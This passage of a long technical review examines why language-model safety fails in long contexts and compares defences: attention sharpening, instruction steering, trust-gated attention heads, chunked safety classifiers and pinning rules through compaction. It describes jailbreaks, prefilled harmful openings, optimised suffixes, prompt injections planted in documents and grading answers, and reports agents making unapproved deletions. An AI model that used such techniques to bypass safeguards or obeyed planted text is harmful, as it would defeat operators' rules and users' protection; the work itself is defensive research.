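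A later test has the same ambiguity. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found that one jailbreak method made gpt-oss-20b produce harmful answers in one of seven categories, while combinations of methods succeeded in up to five. The paper concludes that safety training had not prepared the model for the combinations. It also suggests that the combinations overloaded the model, which is closer to distraction. The test did not control for the added text. *Jailbroken*'s two explanations are still hypotheses, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for such failures are insufficiently understood.

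### Requests that the model processes but does not refuse

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B when a jailbreak succeeds. They measured a harm signal at the end of the request and a refusal signal just after it, then measured both again while the model answered. The table shows the results for a late layer of Llama.

| Change to the request | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
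|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Presentation as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The role-play result agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that models can represent a request as harmful and still comply. The rewording result is more puzzling. The model complied even though the refusal signal was present, so the signal is evidently not enough by itself to produce a refusal.

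Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it. However, the harm signal may come from the new harmful text in the answer, so its return does not prove that the model had recognised the request as harmful. The researchers also took each measurement during the answer at the token where the signals peaked, which makes the signals look stronger.

Both models were then trained to activate the two signals together, and the average attack success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7. This supports the idea that the link between recognising harm and refusing was weak. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could explain some of the improvement.

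Translating a request changes its language without adding text around it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that the same internal direction controls refusal in many languages, but that models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in many of them. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between harmful requests that got past refusal and those the model refused. When they subtracted this difference from the activations of the requests that had got past, the model refused nearly all of them. The model could still refuse in these languages, but harmful requests did not reliably trigger a refusal, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

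Persuasion can also work in a few words. Shida and colleagues attribute the effect of appeals to education or research to competing objectives, because these appeals strengthen the model's reasons to help. Short persuasive prompts count against dilution as a general explanation of jailbreaks, but they don't rule out competition for attention, because Hu and colleagues found that a string of only 60 tokens could draw a lot of attention away from a request.

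### Safety in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins, which the paper calls shallow safety alignment. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers began its answer with a short apology and refusal. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so a model can appear safe after learning little more than the opening.

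The researchers also compared the base and safety-trained models' predictions for each token of a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Attacks on the chat model almost never succeeded when it wrote its own opening. The success rate rose to 42.1% when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when they supplied the first 40.

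Adding five tokens can hardly dilute a request. If every token received equal attention, adding five to a 100-token prompt would reduce the prompt's share of attention by about 5%. Yet those five tokens caused most of the loss of safety. They might still have received a large share of attention because they come just before the next token, but Qi and colleagues did not measure this.

They next trained the chat model on examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The attack success rate fell to 2.8% with five supplied tokens and 4.5% with 40. For optimised suffixes, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. The improvement came from changing the model, not its context, although the extra training may also have changed what the model attends to.

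Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason safety training becomes shallow. When a model learns from an example answer, training raises the score of each correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Training therefore raises the score of a token with a probability of 0.5 by 50 times as much as that of a token with a probability of 0.99. After an apology, the rest of a refusal is easy to predict, so most of the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

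Their proof assumes that these probabilities approach 1. In the Llama models they tested, later probabilities were only around 0.5, so the real effect is probably milder. They also found that inserting harmful text in the middle of an answer could make the answer harmful, even after a long refusal. So a safe opening is not enough to keep an answer safe, and depth alone does not fully describe the weakness.

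However, the model can still refuse after the opening of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model can start refusing partway through a harmful answer if the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted there. By then, the request is further away and makes up less of the context, so simple dilution would not predict this recovery. The harmful answer itself does, though, give the model more evidence of harm.

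In reasoning models, whether the model refuses may be largely settled even earlier. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. The classifier predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the model would eventually refuse. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

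If later reasoning seldom changes the outcome, dilution by that reasoning can't explain many failures to refuse. Zhao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but their attack made the model reason about a puzzle, which may affect refusals differently from its usual reasoning. The early signal also predicts the outcome but may not cause it. It may only reflect how obviously harmful a request is.

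*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method moves the main effect of training from the opening words of a response to an assessment that the model writes before deciding whether to help. But the evidence for shallow training comes from selected models, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against concluding from it that safety as a whole is just a filter added to the model.

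### Why attention weights are weak evidence of cause

A low attention share during a jailbreak does not show that lost attention caused it. Researchers have debated how much attention weights explain since at least 2019. That year, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested them in an older kind of model, a recurrent network with a single attention layer. The weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction.

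Part of the problem was that the network mixed information between words before it applied attention, so a high weight on one word could bring in information from its neighbours. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network without this mixing, the correlation between attention and another measure of importance rose from about 0.37 to 0.65 on film reviews. Current language models mix information between tokens in every layer, so they have the same problem.

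Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention can explain a prediction without being the only possible explanation. Jain and Wallace had chosen alternative weights separately for each example, rather than training a model to produce them. Equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones on some tasks, so there was little for attention to explain, but the learned weights were clearly useful on others. A simpler network that had to identify diabetes from hospital notes scored 0.75 when given the learned weights and 0.40 when given equal weights.

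The debate doesn't rule out attention as an explanation for some behaviours, but researchers have to test each one. Attention sinks make this harder because they attract weight without carrying relevant content. Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's trace faded, but only during a brief period early in training. By the end of training, the first token and punctuation-like tokens in the prompt received much of the weight but carried no information specific to that prompt. A system prompt could therefore receive a large share of attention for reasons unrelated to its rules.

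Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, shows that a model can pay extra attention to the topic in its prompt and still write about a different one. Ou asked reasoning models to write a haiku about one topic, but added to their activations an internal trace of a request about another. The models almost always wrote about the added topic. When the prompt named the true topic again, two of the models gave it two to three times as much attention as usual. Both still wrote about the added topic every time, with or without that attention.

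In another test, the models had to complete a sentence with a name that had already appeared in it. Certain attention heads normally find that name and copy it. After the edit, these heads gave the true name 100% to 120% of their usual attention, but their output carried a different name. This is possible because a head's output depends on the values it collects as well as on its attention weights.

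The experiment edits activations directly, which an ordinary jailbreak cannot do, so it does not show how often this happens in practice. It also provides evidence that attention can matter, because without the edit, removing attention to the true topic made the model abandon that topic every time, while removing the same amount of attention at random did not. Attention to the topic was therefore necessary in normal use, but it was not enough to keep the model on that topic after the edit.

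### What would establish that lost attention is the cause

The most direct test would be to restore the cue's share of attention without changing the text. If dilution causes the failures, this should bring back most refusals without making the model refuse harmless requests, and boosting attention to other text by the same amount should have much less effect. Chen and colleagues' small gain with safety classifiers falls well short of that result.

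Boosting attention to a harmful request might help a model refuse by compensating for poor safety training, so a successful boost doesn't prove that context dilution caused the failure. Researchers could check this by applying the same boost to short jailbreaks in which the request has not lost attention. If it helps just as much there, it aids refusal in general and is weak evidence about what causes failures in long contexts.

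The opposite test would change the text while holding the cue's attention share constant. Researchers could add neutral filler and adjust the relevant attention heads so that the request keeps its share. If the model still became less safe, something other than lost share must be the cause. Masking the filler is a crude version of this test, but it leaves a positional gap that may itself cause errors. Researchers could also translate a request while keeping its share constant. A rise in compliance would then suggest that the cause lies in safety training.

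The effect should also grow with the size of the change, and grow more than it does in a matched control. In Xiang's experiment, the trace of a prompt faded more slowly with each of four increases in the boost. A half-strength boost to the prompt lowered the exponent for fading in a late layer from 0.65 to 0.48, while the same boost to the control passage lowered it only to 0.63. The boost to the prompt raised the model's prediction error by only 2.6%, so damage to the model probably doesn't explain the slower fading. A safety study would need to show a similar pattern in refusals.

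### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Researchers can also compare the explanations without access to a model's internals if they change only one feature of the context at a time. The table gives the simplest prediction of each explanation. It leaves out three other factors that could affect the results: in-context learning, the weak boundary between instructions and data, and positional gaps.

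Mismatched generalisation is the hardest of these explanations to refute. It can also account for failures that increase with length, because safety training may have included few long inputs. Researchers could separate it from dilution by extending safety training to long inputs and checking whether refusals return while the request's share of attention stays low. These causes can also combine. If training has made refusal depend on the answer's first few tokens, a small loss of attention just before them could change the whole answer.

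| Explanation | More neutral text | Rival text in place of neutral text, same length | Cue in a different position | Cue repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | More failures as the cue's share falls | No change | No change | Fewer failures |
| Competition | Little change | More failures | Little change, unless the move favours the rival | Fewer failures if the cue regains attention |
| Deletion | Sudden failures after compaction | No change, unless it affects what the summary keeps | Fewer failures where the software preserves the text | Fewer failures if a copy survives |
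| Competing objectives | No change | More failures only if the text adds pressure to comply | Little change | Little change |
| Mismatched generalisation | More failures if safety training lacked long inputs | More failures only if the input becomes less familiar | More failures in positions that safety training lacked | Little change, unless a copy has a more familiar form |
| Shallow safety training | No change | More failures only if the text changes how the answer opens | Little change | Little change once the answer has begun |

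## Does redirecting attention inside the model make it safer?

Several methods are designed to restore the safety cue's share of attention without changing the text. Some use the model's attention scores to find the cue, while others need a developer to mark it.

### How sharpening works

Temperature sharpening lowers the softmax temperature, T, below its usual value of 1. With T = 0.5, the gap between any two scores doubles, so the highest-scoring tokens gain weight and the rest lose it. The order of the scores stays the same.

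Suppose a harmful request is a single token with an attention score of 3, surrounded by 20 filler tokens that each score 0. The table shows the request's share of attention with and without one competing token that scores 4.

| Context around the request | T = 1 (no change) | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 filler tokens | 0.50 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 20 filler tokens and the rival | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

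Sharpening attention, like length scaling, reverses dilution but makes competition worse when the rival scores higher than the cue. Which of the two scores higher may also vary between heads, so the same temperature could help in one head and hurt in another.

### Attention Sharpening against jailbreaks

Attention Sharpening, a defence by Hu and colleagues, applies the same temperature to every attention head. It redistributes attention only within the prompt, so the split of attention between the prompt and the answer written so far doesn't change.

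They tested it on prompts that had already jailbroken the models, so the attack success rate without a defence was 100%. They measured answer quality on 805 ordinary instructions by counting how often GPT-4 rated the model's answer above one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Answers preferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% → 78.1% |
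| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% → 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% → 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% → 84.4% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% → 80.7% |

Attention Sharpening therefore blocked about half of these jailbreaks with a small loss of quality and no extra computation or memory. The same test included two older defences, the input-altering ones that also restored attention to the harmful request. Token Highlighter, which weakens the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak, did slightly better than Attention Sharpening on both measures (48% attack success and 82.9% of answers preferred), but it has to compute gradients. SmoothLLM, which combines the model's answers to 20 randomly altered copies of the prompt, cut attack success to 29% but also lowered the preference rate to 66.1%.

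The results do not confirm that Attention Sharpening works by restoring attention to the safety cue. Hu and colleagues describe two ways it could succeed. Attention may concentrate on the harmful request, so that the model misses the jailbreak's framing and refuses, or on the framing, so that the model misses the request and cannot answer it. In the second case, the safety cue has lost even more attention. The researchers used a classifier that checks only whether an answer is harmful, so refusals and irrelevant answers both count as successful defences.

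Starting from successful jailbreaks also makes any defence look more effective than it is, because a prompt tuned to one version of a model may fail on a slightly different version. Hu and colleagues therefore optimised new attack strings against the sharpened models. Average attack success fell from 42% without sharpening to 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Most of the improvement came from the weaker models. At the lower temperature, Qwen's rate fell from 63% to 11%, while Llama's fell only from 11% to 9%. The test covered only one family of attacks, and sharpening may simply have made it harder to find a working string.

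### Sharpening selected heads in safety classifiers

The head sharpening that Chen and colleagues propose for safety classifiers avoids part of the ranking problem. It changes only heads that already favour harmful passages over filler. To find them, the researchers calculate each head's selectivity on labelled examples:

`selectivity = (attention per token of the harmful passage) / (attention per token of filler)`

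For example, a head might give 10% of its weight to a 100-token harmful passage and 60% to 30,000 tokens of filler. Its selectivity would be 50. The researchers rank all heads by selectivity at eight input lengths, average the rankings, and keep the top 1%, 5% or 10%. In those heads only, they replace the usual weights with

`softmax(scores / T)`

where T is between 0.1 and 0.7. Once the heads are known, the method can work on a new text without any information about where the harmful passage is.

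The full system first runs the classifier normally and keeps any "unsafe" verdict. If the verdict is "safe", it may run the classifier again with sharpened heads, using settings that depend on the text's length and whether it is a request or an answer. This raised the average score of six classifiers by 12.6 points across five test sets. The score was unsafe recall on two sets and F1, which combines recall with precision, on the other three. Two Nemotron classifiers gained 28.1 and 26.8 points, LlamaGuard3 gained 11.5, and YuFeng-XGuard gained 6.2. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, which already did well, gained only 1.6 and 1.3.

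Most of the effect of length remained after sharpening. Without sharpening, the average F1 score fell from 83 at 250 words to 40 at 32,000. The best single setting at 32,000 words reached only 56. Too much sharpening also lowered scores. With the strongest setting applied to 10% of heads, the score at 250 words fell from 83 to 79.

False alarms on safe texts rose from 16.9% to 21.9% in the main test set but fell on two sets of long answers, from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. The system keeps every "unsafe" verdict from the first run, so it cannot correct a safe text that was wrongly marked unsafe. The drops probably come from first runs that gave no readable verdict, which the researchers count as errors.

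*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* found that heads selected on one dataset can do badly on another, so choosing heads in advance is risky. LongGuard's settings transferred better, with gains of 8.6 to 12.0 points when chat, code or Chinese text replaced the English filler. But the two sets of long-context attacks were designed against chat models, not a sharpened classifier. An attacker who knew about the defence might find harmless-looking text that draws the same heads' attention away from the harmful passage.

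### Steering attention towards instructions

Attention steering increases the attention weight on text that a developer has marked, such as a system prompt, whether or not that text already scores highest. Li and colleagues designed one such method, split-softmax, to counter instruction drift. It changes the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the weights on all other text so that the total is still one. A smaller k gives a stronger boost.

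*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compares three other methods. In selected heads, PASTA reduces the attention weight on everything except the instruction to a hundredth of its value, then rescales the weights to sum to one. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), acts in all heads, but only where the instruction's share of attention is below a target. InstABoost, the method the 2025 Guardieiro paper introduces, adds a constant to the instruction's attention scores in every head, which multiplies its weight by a fixed factor before rescaling.

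The formulas imply quite different shares for the same instruction:

| Method and setting | Share starts at 1% | Share starts at 10% | Share starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 10% | 32% | 71% |
| PASTA, in its selected heads | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| SpotLight, target of 20% | 17% | 18% | 50% |
| InstABoost, weight multiplied by 5 | 5% | 36% | 83% |

InstABoost's fixed factor leaves a very diluted instruction with little attention. Guardieiro and colleagues' theory of steering leads to a similar conclusion. It treats a model's next step as a contest between m rules from the instruction and k rules from other text. If steering multiplies the instruction's weight by M, the other text needs more influence to override it, by a factor of about

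`(m × M + k) / (m + k)`

With M = 5, this factor is 3 when one rule competes with the instruction, but only 1.4 when nine do. The theory is idealised, but it suggests that a fixed boost protects an instruction less as more rules compete with it.

More attention to the instruction also leaves less for the rest of the context. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 70B, stronger split-softmax kept the model closer to its system prompt but lowered its accuracy on general-knowledge questions. Compared with repeating the system prompt at a similar loss of accuracy, split-softmax worked better early in a 16-turn conversation but worse later, when dilution should be greatest. The tests measured whether the model followed instructions such as replying in French, and did not measure safety.

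Boosting attention to an instruction too strongly can make a model ignore the user's question. Guardieiro and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to sound sad and asked it to define art. With SpotLight's attention target set to 40%, the model expressed sadness but never answered the question. Venkateswaran and Contractor likewise found that an extreme target made the output incoherent. InstABoost kept answers more relevant, but most of the 15 tasks Guardieiro and colleagues used involved things like emotion, persona and factual questions. They did not test whether steering restores a safety rule buried in a long context.

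### Boosting the wrong instruction

Steering can make a model less safe if it boosts the wrong text. Guardieiro and colleagues included jailbreaking tasks in their comparison. "Success" on these tasks evidently means complying with a harmful request, since Llama 3 8B scored only 0.6% without any intervention. The model scored 0% with an instruction alone and 59.4% when InstABoost boosted the same instruction. PASTA and SpotLight had almost no effect, at 0% and 2.5%.

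This shows that attention can strengthen an instruction enough to override refusal training. But adding a random vector to the model's activations scored even higher, at 82.5%, so the result does not show that attention has a special role. Several kinds of internal disturbance seem to stop this model from refusing.

For the email assistant, the result of steering depends on what the developer marks. Boosting the company's rule should help. Boosting the whole system prompt would also strengthen an outdated handbook page included in it, and boosting the whole user message would strengthen any line planted in a contract the employee had pasted in. A developer can reduce this danger by marking passages by their source, provided the marks are correct.

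### Learned gates between trusted and untrusted text

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that redirecting attention can reduce prompt injection. Software outside the model labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the message formatting. Each attention head learns a gate for each type, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention weights on tokens of that type. The weights are then rescaled to sum to one.

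Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a planted instruction. If gates multiply its attention to trusted text by 1 and to untrusted text by 0.1, the request's share rises to 91%. Other heads can keep attending to the untrusted text, so the assistant can still summarise an untrusted document such as a contract. Training adjusts only the gates, which are 46,080 numbers in a model with 70 billion parameters, and rewards answers that follow the user over answers that follow a planted instruction.

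Shilov and colleagues trained automated attackers against undefended and defended models, then tried every attacker on each model. The table shows the highest attack success rate in percent. SecAlign, the defense included for comparison, trains a model more broadly to ignore planted instructions.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |

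The attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS-20B reached a success rate of only 3%, compared with 10% for one trained against SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the directly trained attacker succeeded too rarely in training to learn much. A better-trained attacker might therefore succeed more often.

Attackers with access to a model's internals can still defeat the gates. The researchers developed one such attack specifically against gated GPT-OSS-20B. To reach a 50% success rate, it needed 2.6 to 3.6 times as much computation as it did against the undefended or SecAlign version.

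Gating reduces ordinary performance only slightly. On a hard knowledge test with five worked examples in the prompt, gated Llama scored 54.8%, compared with 56.3% for the original and 16.1% for the SecAlign version. The researchers suspect that broader training on a narrow set of examples taught the SecAlign version habits that fail on unfamiliar prompts.

The gates leave the text and the model's other weights unchanged, so the result shows that controlling attention can stop a model from obeying planted text. It is weaker evidence that prompt injection is a form of distraction, because the outside labels also give the model a boundary between instructions and data, and the lack of that boundary was the main rival explanation. The attack tests did not vary context length, so they do not measure the effect of dilution.

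The method also depends on treating outside content as data only. If the employee asks the assistant to carry out the steps in a supplier's document, the gates may suppress instructions the assistant should follow. The developer must be able to modify the model, which rules out most companies that use a closed model through its provider.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) reduces prompt injection without setting attention weights. It takes the activations of every token in a tool's output and subtracts a direction linked to obeying planted instructions. An attacker that adapted to the defence succeeded in 67% to 73% of attempts against undefended models, and CounterSteer cut this to roughly a quarter on the two models tested most thoroughly. It resisted only 13 of 18 attacks that changed a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of an email the user had asked to send. Like the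 gates, CounterSteer needs access to the model's internals and reliable labels for tool outputs. Changing activations can also shift attention indirectly, so its success does not rule out a role for attention.

### Training models to stay on task

Training can also teach a model to stay on task without adjusting its attention each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues trained four open reasoning models to continue with their real task when a prompt contained a planted puzzle. They first trained the models to imitate about 5,100 good answers, then to prefer the undistracted answer in each of 1,500 pairs. The table shows average accuracy in percent when the test prompts also contained puzzles.

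| Model | General knowledge, before → after | Tool use, before → after | Judging answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 57.8 | 31.5 → 51.1 | 5.8 → 57.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 → 60.6 | 31.1 → 46.4 | 3.1 → 32.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 7.2 → 55.1 | 20.4 → 23.8 | 2.4 → 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 30.2 → 39.0 | 19.9 → 22.6 | 5.2 → 3.2 |

The gains were large in some cases, but even Qwen3-8B remained well below the 84.0% it scored on general knowledge with no puzzle in the prompt. Almost all the improvement came from training the models to imitate good answers, as preference training alone had little effect. The training and test prompts used the same kinds of puzzles, so the results don't show how the models would handle an attacker who changed tactics. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure attention, and the models may have learned to recognise planted tasks without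 becoming more focused in general.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trains models on inputs with markers that show each input's structure. The trained model attended more to its instructions at every layer measured, especially in layers 25 to 34, and followed planted instructions less often. The two changes occurred together, but this does not establish that the change in attention caused the drop in successful attacks.

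*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains attention directly. It gives a model a plain prompt and the same prompt with misleading framing, such as a hint about the answer the user wants. Training penalises differences between its attention patterns on the two prompts, so that the framing redirects attention less. For jailbreaks, the plain prompt would be the harmful request alone. The model would need to refuse that request reliably, because otherwise matching its attention pattern would help little.

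### Using attention to raise an alarm

A system can also use attention as a warning sign without changing it, as Attention Tracker does for prompt injection. *AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) passes each user prompt to a small language model whose system prompt instructs it to resist attempts to override its instructions. A separate classifier then uses the attention that the small model's last layer gives to that system prompt to decide whether the user's prompt is a jailbreak.

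With Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.86 on new jailbreaks with precision above 0.99, which implies that it caught about three quarters of them. With Phi-3.5-mini, a safety-trained model, the score fell to 0.62, which implies that it caught fewer than half. GPT-4 scored 0.86 as a detector without safety training and 0.97 with it, but needed much more computation. The small detector needs new training data whenever its system prompt changes.

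The high precision may not carry over to real use. The test contained 577 jailbreaks and 2,000 harmless questions, so more than a fifth of the prompts were attacks. At a precision just above 0.99, about four of the harmless questions would trigger false alarms. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would produce roughly three false alarms for every jailbreak caught. Ordinary users also send some prompts that resemble jailbreaks more closely than simple factual questions do, which could cause more false alarms.

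## Does changing what the model reads make it safer?

Companies that can't change a model's attention still control much of the text in its context. They can split that text up, repeat or label parts of it, or remove some of it. Most of these remedies require few resources, and several work well against accidental failures. They work much less well against attackers who adapt to them.

### Checking a long text in pieces

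Chunked detection splits a long text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and runs a safety classifier on each piece. If the classifier labels any piece unsafe, the whole text counts as unsafe. A harmful passage of 100 words makes up 0.3% of a 32,000-word text but could make up 78% of a 128-word piece.

Chen and colleagues use chunking, like attention sharpening, only on texts that the classifier first labels safe, and they adjust the size of the pieces to the length of the text. This raised the average score of six classifiers by 21.8 points across five test sets, compared with 12.6 points for sharpening. Chunking also removed most of the effect of length. On LongGuard's own texts, the average F1 score fell from 85.0 at 250 words to 79.4 at 32,000, while without chunking it more than halved.

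The two Nemotron classifiers gained about 40 points each, but Qwen3Guard gained only 1.8 and PolyGuard gained nothing. Some of the improvement had little to do with dilution. On inputs with many examples of harmful dialogue, chunking raised YuFeng-XGuard's recall from 10.6% to 100%. Before chunking, 88% of its outputs on these inputs had no readable verdict because the examples disrupted the format of its answers.

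Chunking needs no access to the classifier's internals, but it takes more computation. At 32,000 words, the classifiers processed 2.9 times as many tokens as in a single run, probably in part because each piece needs its own copy of the classifier's instructions.

False alarms are a more serious cost. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless text of N pieces is

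`1 − 0.99^N`

This is 1% for one piece, 47% for 64 pieces and over 99% for 512. The next table shows the average share of safe texts that the six classifiers wrongly labelled unsafe, with the number of pieces in brackets.

| Length of text | 64-word pieces | 512-word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 21.8% (4) | 14.2% (1) |
| 1,000 words | 30.8% (16) | 16.6% (2) |
| 4,000 words | 44.3% (64) | 22.2% (8) |
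| 16,000 words | 64.2% (256) | 29.7% (32) |
| 32,000 words | 75.5% (512) | 34.9% (64) |

If every piece had an independent 14.2% chance of a false alarm, nearly all safe texts with 64 pieces would be wrongly flagged. The actual rate rises more slowly, perhaps because many of the alarms come from the safe test items and few from the Wikipedia filler around them. But the filler had already passed a safety screening, so ordinary documents might cause more false alarms than the table shows. With piece sizes chosen by length, the full system wrongly flagged 29.4% of safe texts in the main test set, compared with 16.9% without chunking.

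Chunking can also miss harm that no single piece contains. One page might describe a person's medical condition and another might ask which common drugs interact badly with it, and a classifier that reads each page alone may find nothing wrong. LongGuard puts the harm in one passage, so its results don't show how often this happens. Overlapping the pieces would help when a boundary cuts a passage in two, but not when the harmful parts are far apart. Chunked detection suits long texts in which the harm is in one place, and is weaker against an attacker who knows the system checks pieces separately.

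### Protecting rules from compaction

Pinning, which puts a rule back into the context after each summary, cut the violation rate after compaction from 30% to 0% in Chen's tests. The rate stayed at 0% when Chen planted text meant to make the summary omit the rule. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

Pinning did not make the agents refuse too much. With the rule pinned, they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase under the spending limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in its original place in the context. Pinning is most useful for rules from a saved memory or a tool, which an operator can't always move into a protected system message. Compaction that kept the oldest part of the conversation also prevented violations, because Chen had put the rule there.

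Chen also looked for cases where pinning fails. Surrounding the relevant rule with 15 other pinned rules caused no violations, and a notice in a tool output that the policy had ended caused violations in only 2% of sessions. A recent message that falsely claimed to be an update from the operator raised the rate to 17%. Adding a label to the pinned rule saying that no later text could override it reduced the rate to 10%, but with 60 sessions in each condition, that is a difference of only about four sessions. Chen argues that a model can't reliably tell a genuine update from a false one when both arrive as text, so the operator's authority has to come from outside the context.

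Pinning also requires a rule that the software can quote. If an employee has twice complained about the assistant copying in an outside consultant, the complaints may imply a rule, but the software has no explicit statement of it to pin.

A person or a program must also identify the rules. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a small language model reads each user message, records any lasting constraint and adds the list to every summary. The list kept 90–95% of constraints, compared with 1–12% for ordinary summaries. On test questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the constraint rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to 93–96%. The extra model took at most 13 seconds to process a context of about 100,000 tokens. The summariser itself, when told to preserve constraints, kept fewer than 40% of them in long chats.

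The register takes rules only from user messages, so it would miss an email rule that the assistant loaded from a policy document. The same restriction keeps out false rules planted in tool outputs, unless a user pastes them into a message.

### Reciting the evidence before answering

Du and colleagues propose that a model first copy out the relevant parts of a long text, then answer in a new context that contains only the copied text and the question. On arithmetic problems with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this method raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler, so not all of the gain came from removing the essays. GPT-4o, which was already good at finding information, gained at most 4 points on questions about long collections of documents.

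Recitation works only if the model copies the right text. Du and colleagues report that open models did worse on the document questions with recitation than without it because they missed relevant passages.

The recitation experiments did not test safety. Recitation may carry some of the same risks as compaction, because anything the model fails to copy, including a safety rule, disappears from the context. The model might also copy a planted line that looks relevant. It might be safer to keep the full context and have the assistant restate the relevant rules before each action, but this would still address lost information rather than defend against an attacker.

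### Reminders, repetition and marking

A reminder restates a rule close to the point where the model needs it. In the inbox experiment, a reminder after compaction prevented only some of the unapproved deletions, so a model can still break a recent, visible rule.

Emphasising or repeating a constraint before compaction also has limited effects. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, one summariser kept 38% of constraints when they were called important, up from 24%. Adding that they applied for the rest of the session did not raise this further. Repeating a constraint in several messages helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

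The 2026 grading study *Important You should give me full credits!* found that defensive instructions did not protect better when they attracted more attention, which suggests that lost attention is not the whole problem. The study compared three instructions meant to stop a planted line in a student's answer from changing the grade. One came before the answer and told Qwen3-4B to treat everything in the answer as data. The other two came after the answer, one as a check for adversarial content and the other as a final constraint on grading.

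| Defensive instruction | Attention it received | Reduction in attention to the planted line |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary before the answer | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| Check after the answer | 0.071 | about 28% |
| Final constraint after the answer | about 0.090 | about 32% |

The final constraint received the most attention, but the boundary did more to reduce attention to the planted line. The study suggests the boundary worked better because it affected how the model interpreted the answer from the start, while the later warnings came after the model had processed the planted line. This fits the idea that prompt injection involves mistaken authority as well as distraction. However, this is a case study of one model, and the instructions differed in wording as well as position. It also measured suppression by attention to the planted line, not by the grades.

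In the study's larger tests, defensive instructions changed ordinary grades by less than 1%, but many attacks still worked. Handwritten planted instructions raised GPT-5-mini's grades in 54% of cases, compared with 6% when PIGuard, a classifier that detects planted instructions, screened the answers. When the attack used many false grading examples instead of an instruction, the rates were 73% and 15%. The comparison favours PIGuard somewhat, because it assumes that the system can give each flagged answer the grade it deserved without the planted text.

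Two other common defences try to make the real task clearer. Marking puts labels or special characters around some of the text to help the model tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. Repetition states the user's task again after the untrusted text. In tests reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), attackers who adapted to these defences raised their success rate against both from as low as 1% to above 95%.

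Repeating the task makes it more prominent but does not show whether another instruction is legitimate. Marking outside content as untrusted cannot help the model follow a rule that is no longer in its context. In Chen's test, the violation rate after compaction was 43% with marking and 40% without. These methods can still prevent some mistakes with ordinary documents, but they offer little protection against a determined attacker.

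### Removing irrelevant or conflicting text

Removing irrelevant text reduces dilution, and removing conflicting text reduces competition. A person can do both for a small set of company documents, but software has to decide what to remove when an agent opens hundreds of web pages and emails.

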